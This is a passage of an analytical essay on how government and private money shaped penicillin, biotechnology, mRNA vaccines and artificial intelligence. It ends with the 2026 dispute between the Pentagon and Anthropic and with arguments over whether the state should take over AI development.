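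Technology companies could still be useful first customers, because they are rich and need the electricity badly enough to pay extra for it. The US Energy Department, quoted by Pielke, estimates that a well-run first plant would cost about $6,200 per kilowatt and that later ones might cost $3,600, but only after ten to twenty reactors of the same kind have been built. But the companies have spread their support over several designs. Amazon's partner cools its reactor with gas, Google's with molten salt, and two of Meta's with liquid metal. This may finally give alternatives to light-water reactors a fair test, but it makes it less likely that anyone will build twenty of the same reactor soon.

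## Medicines and biotechnology

The government still pays for much of the science in medical research, although drug companies have run large laboratories for decades. No public agency has ever left this field to firms in the way that the NSF left the Internet to them when it closed its backbone. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2008 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 28 percent of American medical research, drug companies 37 percent and biotechnology firms 15 percent. Leung dates the commercial phase of biotechnology from 1980, yet NIH funding kept growing steadily for most of the next two decades.

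### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming noticed in London in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but he could not purify the substance responsible, penicillin. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford purified it around 1940, partly with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. British companies could not mass-produce penicillin in wartime, so the Oxford group took its methods to the United States.

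A US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, had long experience of growing moulds in vats. According to USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*, the best strain for making penicillin came from a mouldy melon in a local market. Between 1941 and 1944, better strains and methods raised the yield from 4 to 900 units per millilitre.

American companies were doubtful about penicillin at first. The Committee on Medical Research, part of Vannevar Bush's wartime office, persuaded some of them to take part and organised the clinical trials. The War Production Board then contacted 175 possible producers and worked with about 20, which received equipment and technical help. One was Pfizer, which had little experience with drugs but made citric acid by fermentation. The price of a dose fell from $20 in July 1943 to 55 cents three years later.

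Historians disagree about why the firms cooperated. Quinn (2013), in *Rethinking antibiotic research and development*, argues that the programme did not rely on economic incentives. Sampat (2015), in *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals*, writes that the firms had no patent on penicillin itself and had to share their production methods, but that subsidies and a guaranteed buyer made the work profitable. Sampat's account is more convincing because a guaranteed buyer is also an incentive, though Quinn is right that the firms did not need a monopoly.

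Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in occupied France had Fleming's strain of the mould, but by the end of the war they had made only enough penicillin for about 30 patients, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*.

### What the wartime programme left behind

The committee spent about $21 million, or $400 million in today's money, on some 570 contracts, and many of them failed. Its chemists never found a practical way to synthesise penicillin. It examined more than 14,000 compounds against malaria, but the military ended up relying on an existing drug.

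To find longer-term effects, Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, compared medical papers from 1930 to 1970 in subjects that the committee had supported with papers in other subjects. Supported subjects that had attracted little research before the war grew much faster than the rest afterwards, and their output of papers was still 50 to 100 percent higher in 1970. Basic research in these subjects grew at least as much as clinical research, although the committee had wanted practical results. Practical work thus came before the growth in basic research, the reverse of the order in the linear model. In the 1950s, drug categories that the committee had supported also produced one or two more new drugs a year than other categories, and antibiotics do not explain the whole difference.

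The committee did not choose its subjects at random, and some of the drug research it supported was already growing before the Second World War. Gross and Sampat checked whether war alone might explain the results by looking at medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no such programme, and found little effect. This supports their argument, though chemists in 1918 had far fewer promising drugs to pursue.

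NIH took over about forty of the committee's contracts and copied its use of outside scientists to judge proposals, but not its close management. Researchers applying to NIH mostly chose their own subjects, and companies had to turn the results into drugs.

So many firms could make penicillin that Pfizer's president called it a way to "lose your shirt in a hurry". He said the same of streptomycin, the first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis. Merck had helped to pay for the streptomycin research at Rutgers University in return for exclusive patent rights, but the university's Selman Waksman persuaded the company to give them up. Drug companies then used their wartime skills to look for antibiotics that they could patent and sell alone. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission accused six companies of rigging the price of one of these drugs, tetracycline. Time's *Government dissent on wonder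 drugs* reported that tetracycline made up 7 percent of the industry's sales by volume and 24 percent by value.

### Recombinant DNA and Genentech

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a way to move genes between organisms. They used an enzyme to cut DNA at particular points, inserted a gene into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene, and scientists can make it produce the protein that the gene encodes. They call the altered DNA recombinant.

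NIH grants had supported the work, and NIH let the universities keep the patent rights. Stanford applied for a patent in 1974 and received the first one in December 1980. It offered licences to any company, at first for $10,000 a year plus a small royalty on products, so the patents worked more like a small tax on the industry than a monopoly. By the time they expired in 1997, 468 companies had taken licences and the universities had earned about $255 million.

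Boyer founded Genentech in 1976 with Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist. Owen (2017) explains in *Lessons from the US* that the large drug companies were slow to see the value of the technique because it had little in common with their chemistry. Eli Lilly, however, was interested because it made insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cows and feared that supplies would not keep up with the number of diabetics. In 1978 it bought the rights to make and sell human insulin with Genentech's method, and regulators approved the product in 1982.

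Genentech sold shares to the public in October 1980, before it had a drug on the market. The price rose from $35 to $71 on the first day, and dozens of other firms followed. Few of them could afford large clinical trials or a sales force, so most depended on older companies for both. Roche of Switzerland bought 60 percent of Genentech in 1990.

Britain made an equally important discovery in the mid-1970s, when César Milstein and Georges Köhler, working at a public laboratory in Cambridge, learned how to make large quantities of identical antibodies, which are now the basis of many drugs. The government body responsible for patents did not apply for one. But a patent alone would not have given Britain an industry like America's. American investors were more willing to finance new firms, and in 1987 the United States spent $7.3 billion on academic research in the life sciences, almost five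 times as much as Germany and more than eight times as much as Britain.

### Did the Bayh-Dole Act matter?

Before 1980 the US government usually owned the inventions it had paid for, and universities that wanted the rights had to negotiate with each agency. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small firms keep their patents and license them, including to a single company. Universities had to share royalties with the inventors. The government kept the right to use each invention free of charge. It could also "march in" and license other producers if the owner failed to make the invention available on reasonable terms.

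Supporters argued that no company would pay for trials of a drug that its rivals could copy. They pointed out that the government held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. That percentage was misleading, because many of the patents came from defence contractors that had declined to keep the rights.

Patenting by American universities was already growing in the 1970s, and it rose from fewer than 400 patents in 1980 to more than 3,000 a year by 2000. Biotechnology contributed by giving universities much more to patent, as did the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. Mowery, Sampat and two other economists studied Stanford, the University of California and Columbia, and concluded that much of the increase would have happened without the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Stanford's application for the Cohen-Boyer patents,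 six years before the Act, supports their view.

Norway provides a better test of whether ownership matters. Until 2003 its professors owned their inventions outright. The government then gave universities most of the rights, as in the American system. Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones found that patents and start-ups by university researchers fell by about half after the change. This suggests that the inventor's share is important, but it does not show that Bayh-Dole was harmful, because American professors had never had such complete ownership. The Act probably made licensing quicker and helped with drugs that needed a single committed company, but it did not create the biotechnology industry.

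### Tracing grants to patents and drugs

The contribution of NIH grants is hard to measure because the agency may direct money to fields that were about to produce drugs anyway. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this problem by using NIH's funding rules. Panels of scientists score each application, and each NIH institute funds the best ones until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally good, so a field with more of them above it gets extra money largely by luck.

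If a field with ten applications near the cutoff could expect five grants but gets seven, the extra two are a windfall. The researchers tested whether firms later took out more patents in fields with windfalls. They counted all patents on related subjects, including those that did not cite NIH-funded papers, so the total would also reflect any crowding out, where grants replaced the firms' own work.

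"Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting" estimates that an extra $10 million in grants led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every $3.7 million. Earlier drafts of the paper gave figures between 2.3 and 3.1, so the exact number is uncertain. Half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, which fits Nelson's point that the uses of research are hard to predict. Most patents never lead to a medicine.

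Galkina Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018), in *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, started instead from the 210 new drugs that American regulators approved in those years. They searched for papers on each drug and on its targets, usually proteins that the drug acts on. They found about 2.1 million papers and linked 29 percent of them to NIH grants. Every drug had some NIH-funded research connected with it, and this research cost $115 billion in total.

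This method shows a connection, but not that the drugs needed the research. A paper counts if it concerns the right protein, even if nobody at the company read it, and some of the papers appeared after the drug had been approved. But the search missed general tools, such as methods for reading genes, that helped with many drugs.

Public laboratories invent a minority of drugs themselves. Galkina Cleary and colleagues cite an estimate that public institutions held patents on 9.3 percent of new drugs approved from 1990 to 2007. Owen gives just over 20 percent for the same period, but that figure probably covers only drugs that regulators considered important enough to review quickly.

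### Who pays for what

Most of the cost of a new drug comes after the discovery. A company has to test the drug on animals, then on healthy volunteers, then on patients, sometimes thousands of them, and most drugs that enter human trials fail. Galkina Cleary and colleagues cite an estimate that companies spend $1.4 billion for each drug they bring to market, including the cost of failures. The total exceeds $2.5 billion when it includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during the years of development.

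The table applies the $1.4 billion estimate to the same 210 drugs.

| Spending connected with the 210 drugs | Amount |
|---|---|
| NIH grants for research on the targets, 2000–2016 | $103 billion |
| NIH grants for research on the drugs themselves, 2000–2016 | $12.5 billion |
| Companies' own spending, at $1.4 billion per drug | about $294 billion |

Public money contributed to every drug, mainly through research on how diseases work, while firms paid for most of the development, which mainly involved testing particular compounds.

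The figure of $294 billion for companies' spending may be too high, because it relies on confidential data from large firms. Another estimate, based on the public accounts of mostly smaller companies, puts the average cost per drug at $1.3 billion, including investors' returns. Even half of the $294 billion would be far more than NIH spent on the drugs themselves.

Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues, in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, extended earlier work to drugs approved up to 2019 and concluded that NIH spent no less per drug than industry did. That result depends on counting all spending on research into a drug's target as part of that drug's cost, although the same research may help with other drugs, or with none.

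### Messenger RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. A vaccine can use it to make the body produce a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Researchers first had to solve several problems, most of them with the help of public money.

The immune system attacked artificial RNA, but Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed in 2005 that changing one of the RNA's chemical building blocks largely prevented this. NIH grants supported the work, but reviewers had repeatedly rejected Karikó's own applications, and the university had demoted her. RNA also breaks down quickly, so scientists at the University of British Columbia and several small companies developed fatty particles to protect it. NIH and university researchers studying another coronavirus learned how to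 hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize.

The military and biodefence agencies wanted vaccines they could order quickly against an unknown disease. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, awarded Moderna, a young company in Massachusetts, up to $25 million. In 2016 the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which prepares for epidemics and biological attacks, promised it up to $125 million for a Zika vaccine. Private investors risked over $2 billion on Moderna before it had a product to sell.

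Hussain Lalani and colleagues found in a 2023 *BMJ* paper that the US government directly spent $337 million on the technology behind mRNA covid-19 vaccines before the pandemic, and $31.6 billion on the vaccines after it began. Of the later spending, $29.2 billion bought doses and $2.2 billion funded clinical trials. The early total is small partly because it excludes research only indirectly related to the vaccines.

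In 2020 the American government paid for most of Moderna's trials and ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer refused American development money, but its German partner BioNTech accepted up to €375 million from the German government. The American government also ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer, for $1.95 billion if regulators authorised the vaccine. Both companies could therefore start large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators authorised both that December, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

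The orders resembled the wartime purchases of penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2021) note in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that such comparisons were common at the time. One difference is that the government did not make Moderna and Pfizer share their methods with other manufacturers.

Government funding did not guarantee an effective vaccine. The German government paid €300 million for a 23 percent share of CureVac, whose vaccine used unmodified RNA. The vaccine was only 48 percent effective in a large trial in 2021, and the company withdrew it.

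### The American cancellations of 2025

In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for vaccines against pandemic influenza. In August it announced that BARDA would wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airways. The department preferred an older method that uses whole inactivated viruses.

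Kennedy's criticism is partly right, since the vaccines' protection against catching COVID-19 is limited and fades within months. But they gave much stronger protection against severe illness and death. He also overlooks their speed of development, which was why BARDA had wanted them. Moderna's vaccine entered human trials about nine weeks after the virus's genetic sequence became public, and in a new pandemic, having a vaccine a few months sooner could save many lives.

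The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund based in Norway, agreed in December 2025 to pay up to $54 million towards a final trial of Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccine, which kept one advanced project going with much less money. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, because of opposition in the United States. The next month American regulators refused to review its seasonal influenza vaccine, then reversed the decision about a week later. A pandemic vaccine has no large commercial market, because the pandemic may never come, and companies will find it harder to plan around government support if officials can withdraw it this quickly.

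### Has the public paid twice?

Critics of drug prices say Americans pay for the research as taxpayers, then pay again as patients. A common example is Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, invented with NIH and Army grants. Its American list price exceeded $150,000 a year, several times what other rich countries paid. Patients asked the government to use its "march-in" power under the Bayh-Dole Act to license a cheaper version. NIH refused in 2023, and the government has never used this power for any drug.

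The companies answer that taxes pay for research that usually stops well short of a medicine, while prices repay the cost of trials, including the many that fail. The public also sometimes gets money back. The university sold its rights to Xtandi royalties for about $520 million, and Moderna paid NIH $400 million to use the agency's spike protein technology.

Past experience partly supports the companies' position. From 1989, NIH required firms that developed drugs with its scientists to charge reasonable prices. It dropped the rule in 1995 because it believed the rule was discouraging firms from joining projects, and the number of agreements with firms then rose sharply. Critics reply that many of the new agreements covered only the supply of research materials.

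But the companies' answer does not justify any particular price. A firm with a patent charges what buyers will pay, whatever its research cost. The US government paid Moderna about $15 a dose in 2020, and the company set a list price of around $129 in 2023, although the public had paid for most of the original trials. Smaller orders and single-dose packaging explain part of the increase, but the cost of developing the vaccine cannot explain the increase.

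The public can also benefit from free research without lower prices, if the prospect of profit leads firms to develop more drugs. How much the public gains depends on how good the extra drugs are. Even if the government used its march-in power freely, it would have limited effect on prices, because the power applies only to inventions made with federal money. Most NIH spending goes to research on targets, which seldom gives the government any rights over the drugs that follow. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, has more influence because it buys so many drugs. A 2022 law lets it negotiate the prices of some of them, and the first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026.

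## Artificial intelligence: from public grants to company laboratories

Artificial intelligence (AI) relied on public money for longer than any of the three technologies on which Leung based the life-cycle model. Leung dates AI's opening phase from 1956 to 2012. Researchers repeatedly promised more than they could deliver, and companies that entered the field often left.

### Defence grants and the first cuts

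The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation helped fund. IBM and AT&T set up small research programmes in the same decade. According to the National Research Council, they cut the programmes back and turned to practical subjects such as speech recognition once they saw that fundamental work might not lead to a product for over ten years.

From the 1960s to the 1990s, ARPA, the Pentagon agency behind the ARPANET, provided most US funding for AI research, mainly to Stanford, MIT and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Leung nevertheless classes AI as civilian in origin, because academics started it and military interest fluctuated. That classification understates how much the academics depended on one military agency, though in the 1960s the agency asked for little in return. Allen Newell, a leading researcher at Carnegie, recalled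 that once the money arrived, "we did what we thought was right with it".

The early programs could prove theorems and play draughts. Many of them worked by trying out possibilities, but the number of possibilities grew too fast for the computers of the time. A program with ten choices at each step faces 100,000 combinations after five steps and ten billion after ten.

Governments cut their funding after two critical reports. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised American agencies, reported slow progress in machine translation, and the agencies withdrew nearly all their support for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not lived up to its "grandiose objectives", and the council then stopped funding most British work in the field.

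Leung thinks Lighthill's survey also led to the American cuts. It may have contributed, but Congress had already passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which stopped the Defense Department from funding research with no direct and apparent military use. ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, began to ask for results. In one project, it offered $3 million a year for five years to groups that could make a computer understand continuous speech. DARPA dropped this research in the mid-1970s and returned to it in 1984. IBM and a smaller firm, Dragon Systems, finally sold continuous-speech programs for personal computers in the 1990s.

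### The Strategic Computing programme

Companies returned to AI in the early 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One of the first, DENDRAL, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules. Annual sales of expert systems grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to $2 billion in 1988.

DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, and committed about $1 billion to it over ten years. Companies received 60 percent of the money. To interest the armed services, DARPA promised the Army a driverless vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles.

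Vision and language proved much harder than researchers had expected, and expert systems were of little use outside narrow subjects. After 1987, cheap desktop computers ruined several companies that made specialized AI computers. By the end of the decade, DARPA's computing managers had decided that AI was not the "next wave" after all, and they cut everything without direct military relevance.

The programme did have some lasting results. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon, working partly with its money, trained a small neural network to steer a van along a road, though nobody in 1983 had expected neural networks to become the most important approach. DARPA held races for driverless vehicles from 2004 to 2007, and Google hired the leader of a winning team to start its own car project.

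### Neural networks and ImageNet

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The US Navy paid for an early version, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. It had only one layer of adjustable weights, and most researchers lost interest when they understood how little such a network could learn.

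In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers. It starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed. In their paper, they thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding. The foundation's money came from the sale of the System Development Corporation, which had written the software for the Air Force's SAGE air-defence system. Air Force spending in the 1950s therefore unintentionally helped to fund neural network research thirty years later.

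Private laboratories also contributed. In 1989, Yann LeCun, at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. Hinton had moved to Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked military funding, and Canadian public grants supported his group through the years when few others believed in the method.

By the 2000s the networks lacked examples to learn from. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began in 2007 to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Li had trouble winning federal grants for it at first, but the National Science Foundation and companies such as Google and Microsoft eventually funded it. Tens of thousands of people, hired through an online marketplace run by Amazon, labelled more than 14 million pictures.

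Li's team also ran a yearly contest in which programs had five guesses to identify the object in each photograph. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, failed on 15 percent of the pictures, while the next best entry failed on 26 percent. Hinton's team had trained its network in about a week on two graphics cards. Governments had paid for much of the research and some of the data, but companies had developed the cards to sell to millions of video game players.

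### Why the work moved to companies

Google bought Hinton's three-person company in 2013, reportedly for $44 million. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. They also found that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which covers a broader category of "notable" models, companies made nearly 90 percent of such models in 2024 and more than 90 percent in 2025.

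The cost of computing explains most of the change. The AI Index estimates that the computing for the first Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cost about $900 in 2017. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is $78 million, more than 80,000 times as much. That equals a year's funding from over 300 typical NSF grants.

Governments could have bought large computers for universities, as they did in the 1950s and with the supercomputer centres of the 1980s. In 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build a shared national facility for AI research. The NSF opened only a small pilot the following year.

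Data gave companies a smaller advantage. Google had voice recordings and could put neural networks for speech recognition on its Android phones by 2012. But language models learn mostly from text, which anyone with enough storage can copy from the Web. Using that text became expensive later, when authors and publishers sued. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, a sum few universities could have afforded.

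Universities could not match company salaries either. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit, and in 2025 Meta offered a few researchers pay packages worth over $100 million. Leung points out that companies also copied university habits, let their staff publish and opened offices near well-known professors.

Company laboratories produced a great deal of basic research, which Arrow's theory would not have predicted. Google's researchers invented the Transformer and published it, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which reached the market before any comparable Google product. But Arrow's reasoning explains well why the leading laboratories stopped publishing many details of their best models once the results became valuable to rivals.

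### What the public and private sums buy

The largest American public programme for AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, data and facilities. Their goals include finding the causes of chronic disease, planning the electricity grid and speeding up the design of weapons parts.

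The 278 research projects that news reports often mention alongside the $5 billion account for only a small part of it at most. The Energy Department chose them from applications to a call worth $293 million, or about $1 million per project. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit groups four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), which also states that selection does not commit the department to pay. The largest project, worth $60 million over three years, is intended to halve the time it takes to develop a reactor, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

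Private investors work on a different scale. In *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most ever. The agency amounts in the table come from GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, and some overlap.

| Sum | Who provides it | What it buys |
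|---|---|---|
| $293 million | Energy Department | The 278 projects |
| $380 million | National Science Foundation, with the Astera Institute | Twenty laboratories in which AI runs experiments |
| Over $1.3 billion | Defense Department, fiscal 2027 | Its share of the mission, including work on biological threats |
| Over $5 billion | All the agencies together | The whole Genesis Mission |
| $81 billion | Buyers of Anthropic's shares | Mostly computing for Anthropic; about $2 billion goes to earlier shareholders |
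| $900 billion | Anthropic, over the coming years | Leases and other contracts for computing, $70 billion of it due within 12 months |

Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares, at $83 each, so it received roughly $79 billion before fees. That would cover its computing contracts for little more than a year. It also has revenue from customers but makes a loss under standard accounting rules.

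The Genesis money, by contrast, helps scientists use AI, and the Energy Department's teams will get some of their advanced models from industry partners. The pledge may also add less new funding than it appears to. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reports that the money will come from existing agency budgets and that total federal spending on science was due to fall in 2027. Members of Congress also asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration was holding back. The universities that trained the first generation of AI researchers could therefore end up with more money for applying AI and less for other work.

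### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to impose its terms on Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory that already supplied the Defense Department. According to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government rejected any restrictions.

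On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that both men announced their orders on social media without citing any legal authority. The Pentagon then sent two letters that relied on different statutes. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

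| Date in 2026 | California federal court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the first designation for the time being | – |
| April | – | Three judges refuse to block the second, but agree to decide quickly |
| August | The court rules largely for Anthropic | – |
| September | – | A divided panel upholds the designation |
| October | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

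The California court ruled on free speech grounds, finding that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public comments about the safe use of its models, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority in Washington accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The designation upheld in Washington still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

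The government's concern about dependence is reasonable. A commander cannot rely on a system whose maker might object to a mission or change how the software behaves. SpaceX's threat to withdraw its Dragon capsule raised the same worry. But the Pentagon could have addressed its concern about dependence by buying from another supplier, as any customer may. The supply-risk label goes further by treating a refusal during contract talks like a sabotage risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

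Despite the dispute, Anthropic held its record share sale eight weeks after the appeals court ruled against it. An AI company in 2026 can do without the Pentagon's business, whereas a chipmaker that lost its government orders in the early 1960s would have lost most of the market for integrated circuits.

### Washington's task force and China's controls

In October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, so it will probably prioritize security over research or consumer protection.

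China has given its companies national targets, but its government, like that of the United States, now depends on AI laboratories it does not run. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to become the leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It committed more than $2 billion to an industrial park and named national champions to spread the technology. But the Chinese model that most surprised American observers, in January 2025, came from DeepSeek, a small company financed by a hedge fund.

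China's commerce ministry has also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. That exemption leaves a large gap, because Chinese laboratories have published many of their best models for anyone to download.

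### Leung's predictions after seven years

Companies face more legal constraint, as Leung predicted in 2019, though much of it has come from outside Washington. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission power to inspect general-purpose models and fine their makers. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The Trump administration revoked most of the federal rules it inherited and tried to discourage state laws. Federal policy may change in 2027, because the Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, have promised to crack down on the industry.

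Leung's most accurate prediction has been that pressure to serve national defence would grow. Leung also expected companies to split, with lesser-known contractors selling to the military while some famous firms refused on principle, but most of the famous firms came to accept military work. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. That July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later quarrelled with the government over the conditions of sale, and the government responded far more harshly than Leung had foreseen.

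Leung correctly predicted that the United States would turn to export controls, but expected them to cover AI software and research, where they would not work very well. Since October 2022, the most important American controls have applied to advanced chips and the machines that make them, which are easier to stop at a border than files are. The forecast was fairly safe, since the Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on AI.

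Whether researchers have lost influence depends on which ones. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones, and the company did not renew the contract. Leung suspected this success would not last. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Academic researchers may lose influence too, because the White House has proposed letting political appointees choose which grant applications to fund, a decision that other scientists now largely make.

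A few researchers have become extremely powerful by starting companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Researchers have kept their bargaining power when it helps their company grow, but they have lost much of it when they oppose the company's customers.

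The predictions did well on balance, but they support the model only modestly because Leung deliberately kept them conservative and based them partly on trends already visible in 2018. Leung also warned that AI might prove an exception if private companies became unusually powerful. That warning looks sensible given that there is a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### Private competence against state control

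Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments keep changing how they deal with such companies because they face a trade-off between expertise and control. A government wants the best technology, which comes from experts who are free to work as they like, but it also wants to be sure that they will build what it needs and will not supply its rivals. Tight control makes the experts less useful, but without it they may ignore the government.

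In their theory, a government values private competence when technology changes fast, and control when rivalry with other states is strong. Different combinations of these two outside pressures produce four ways of governing.

| Technological change | Rivalry between states | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Builds up abilities jointly with companies |
| Strong | Moderate | Relies on voluntary codes and loose contracts |
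| Moderate | Strong | Builds its own laboratories and does without companies |
| Strong | Strong | Lets companies do the work under strict rules, with inspections and penalties |

Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons and find that it passed through all four in this order. Each leaves the government with too little competence or too little control, so officials try another.

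The theory fits the Anthropic case in one important respect, because the Pentagon cut itself off from one of the most capable suppliers when it insisted on full control. But the theory assumes that the state sets the rules and the company tries to escape them, whereas here the company tried to set rules for the state, and the government wanted none. The theory also does not easily explain why a government would loosen the rules for AI companies in general while imposing a severe penalty on one of them. "Strong" and "moderate" are also matters of judgement, so the scheme is fairly easy to fit to events afterwards.

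### Should the state take over?

Some people think strict rules for companies will not be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI.

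Supporters of a central project argue that AI may soon be able to outperform the best scientists and break into protected computers, which would give whoever controls it power that normally belongs only to states. A company's directors do not answer to voters, and its guards cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. The United States made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946 for similar reasons.

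In 1946 the government already owned the plants and secrets of atomic energy, whereas in AI companies own the chips and models and employ the skilled people. A rival state laboratory would have to match the spending of firms like Anthropic, which owes $70 billion for computing in a single year. Seizing the companies would be cheaper, but many researchers might leave. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson add in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that a single project would put enormous power in the hands of a few people and remove the competitors who might check them.

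Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis think a government takeover is unlikely. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), they expect the government to gain control gradually through many separate policies. It could demand better protection against theft, require tests before release, screen staff, ration exports, take shares or write conditions into contracts. The best argument for this approach is that officials can deal with a particular danger without running a laboratory, and can reverse a measure that fails. The stake the government took in Intel in 2025 shows how quickly such a policy can appear. The weakness of the approach is that officials may use these powers for other purposes, such as punishing a critic, and that nobody votes on the policies as a whole.

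Those who prefer private leadership can point out that companies have made nearly all the leading models since 2012. Several companies compete, so customers and staff can leave one that behaves badly. The Pentagon did poorly when it tried to lead commercial technology after becoming a minor customer, as with the Ada programming language and the VHSIC chips.

But competition also makes it hard for any company to be careful on its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later the company was raising money to pay for its $900 billion of computing, which it can afford only if it keeps growing. Anthropic has given a separate trust the power to elect most of its directors, partly to resist this kind of pressure. Ortutay describes such arrangements as untested in companies of this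 size.

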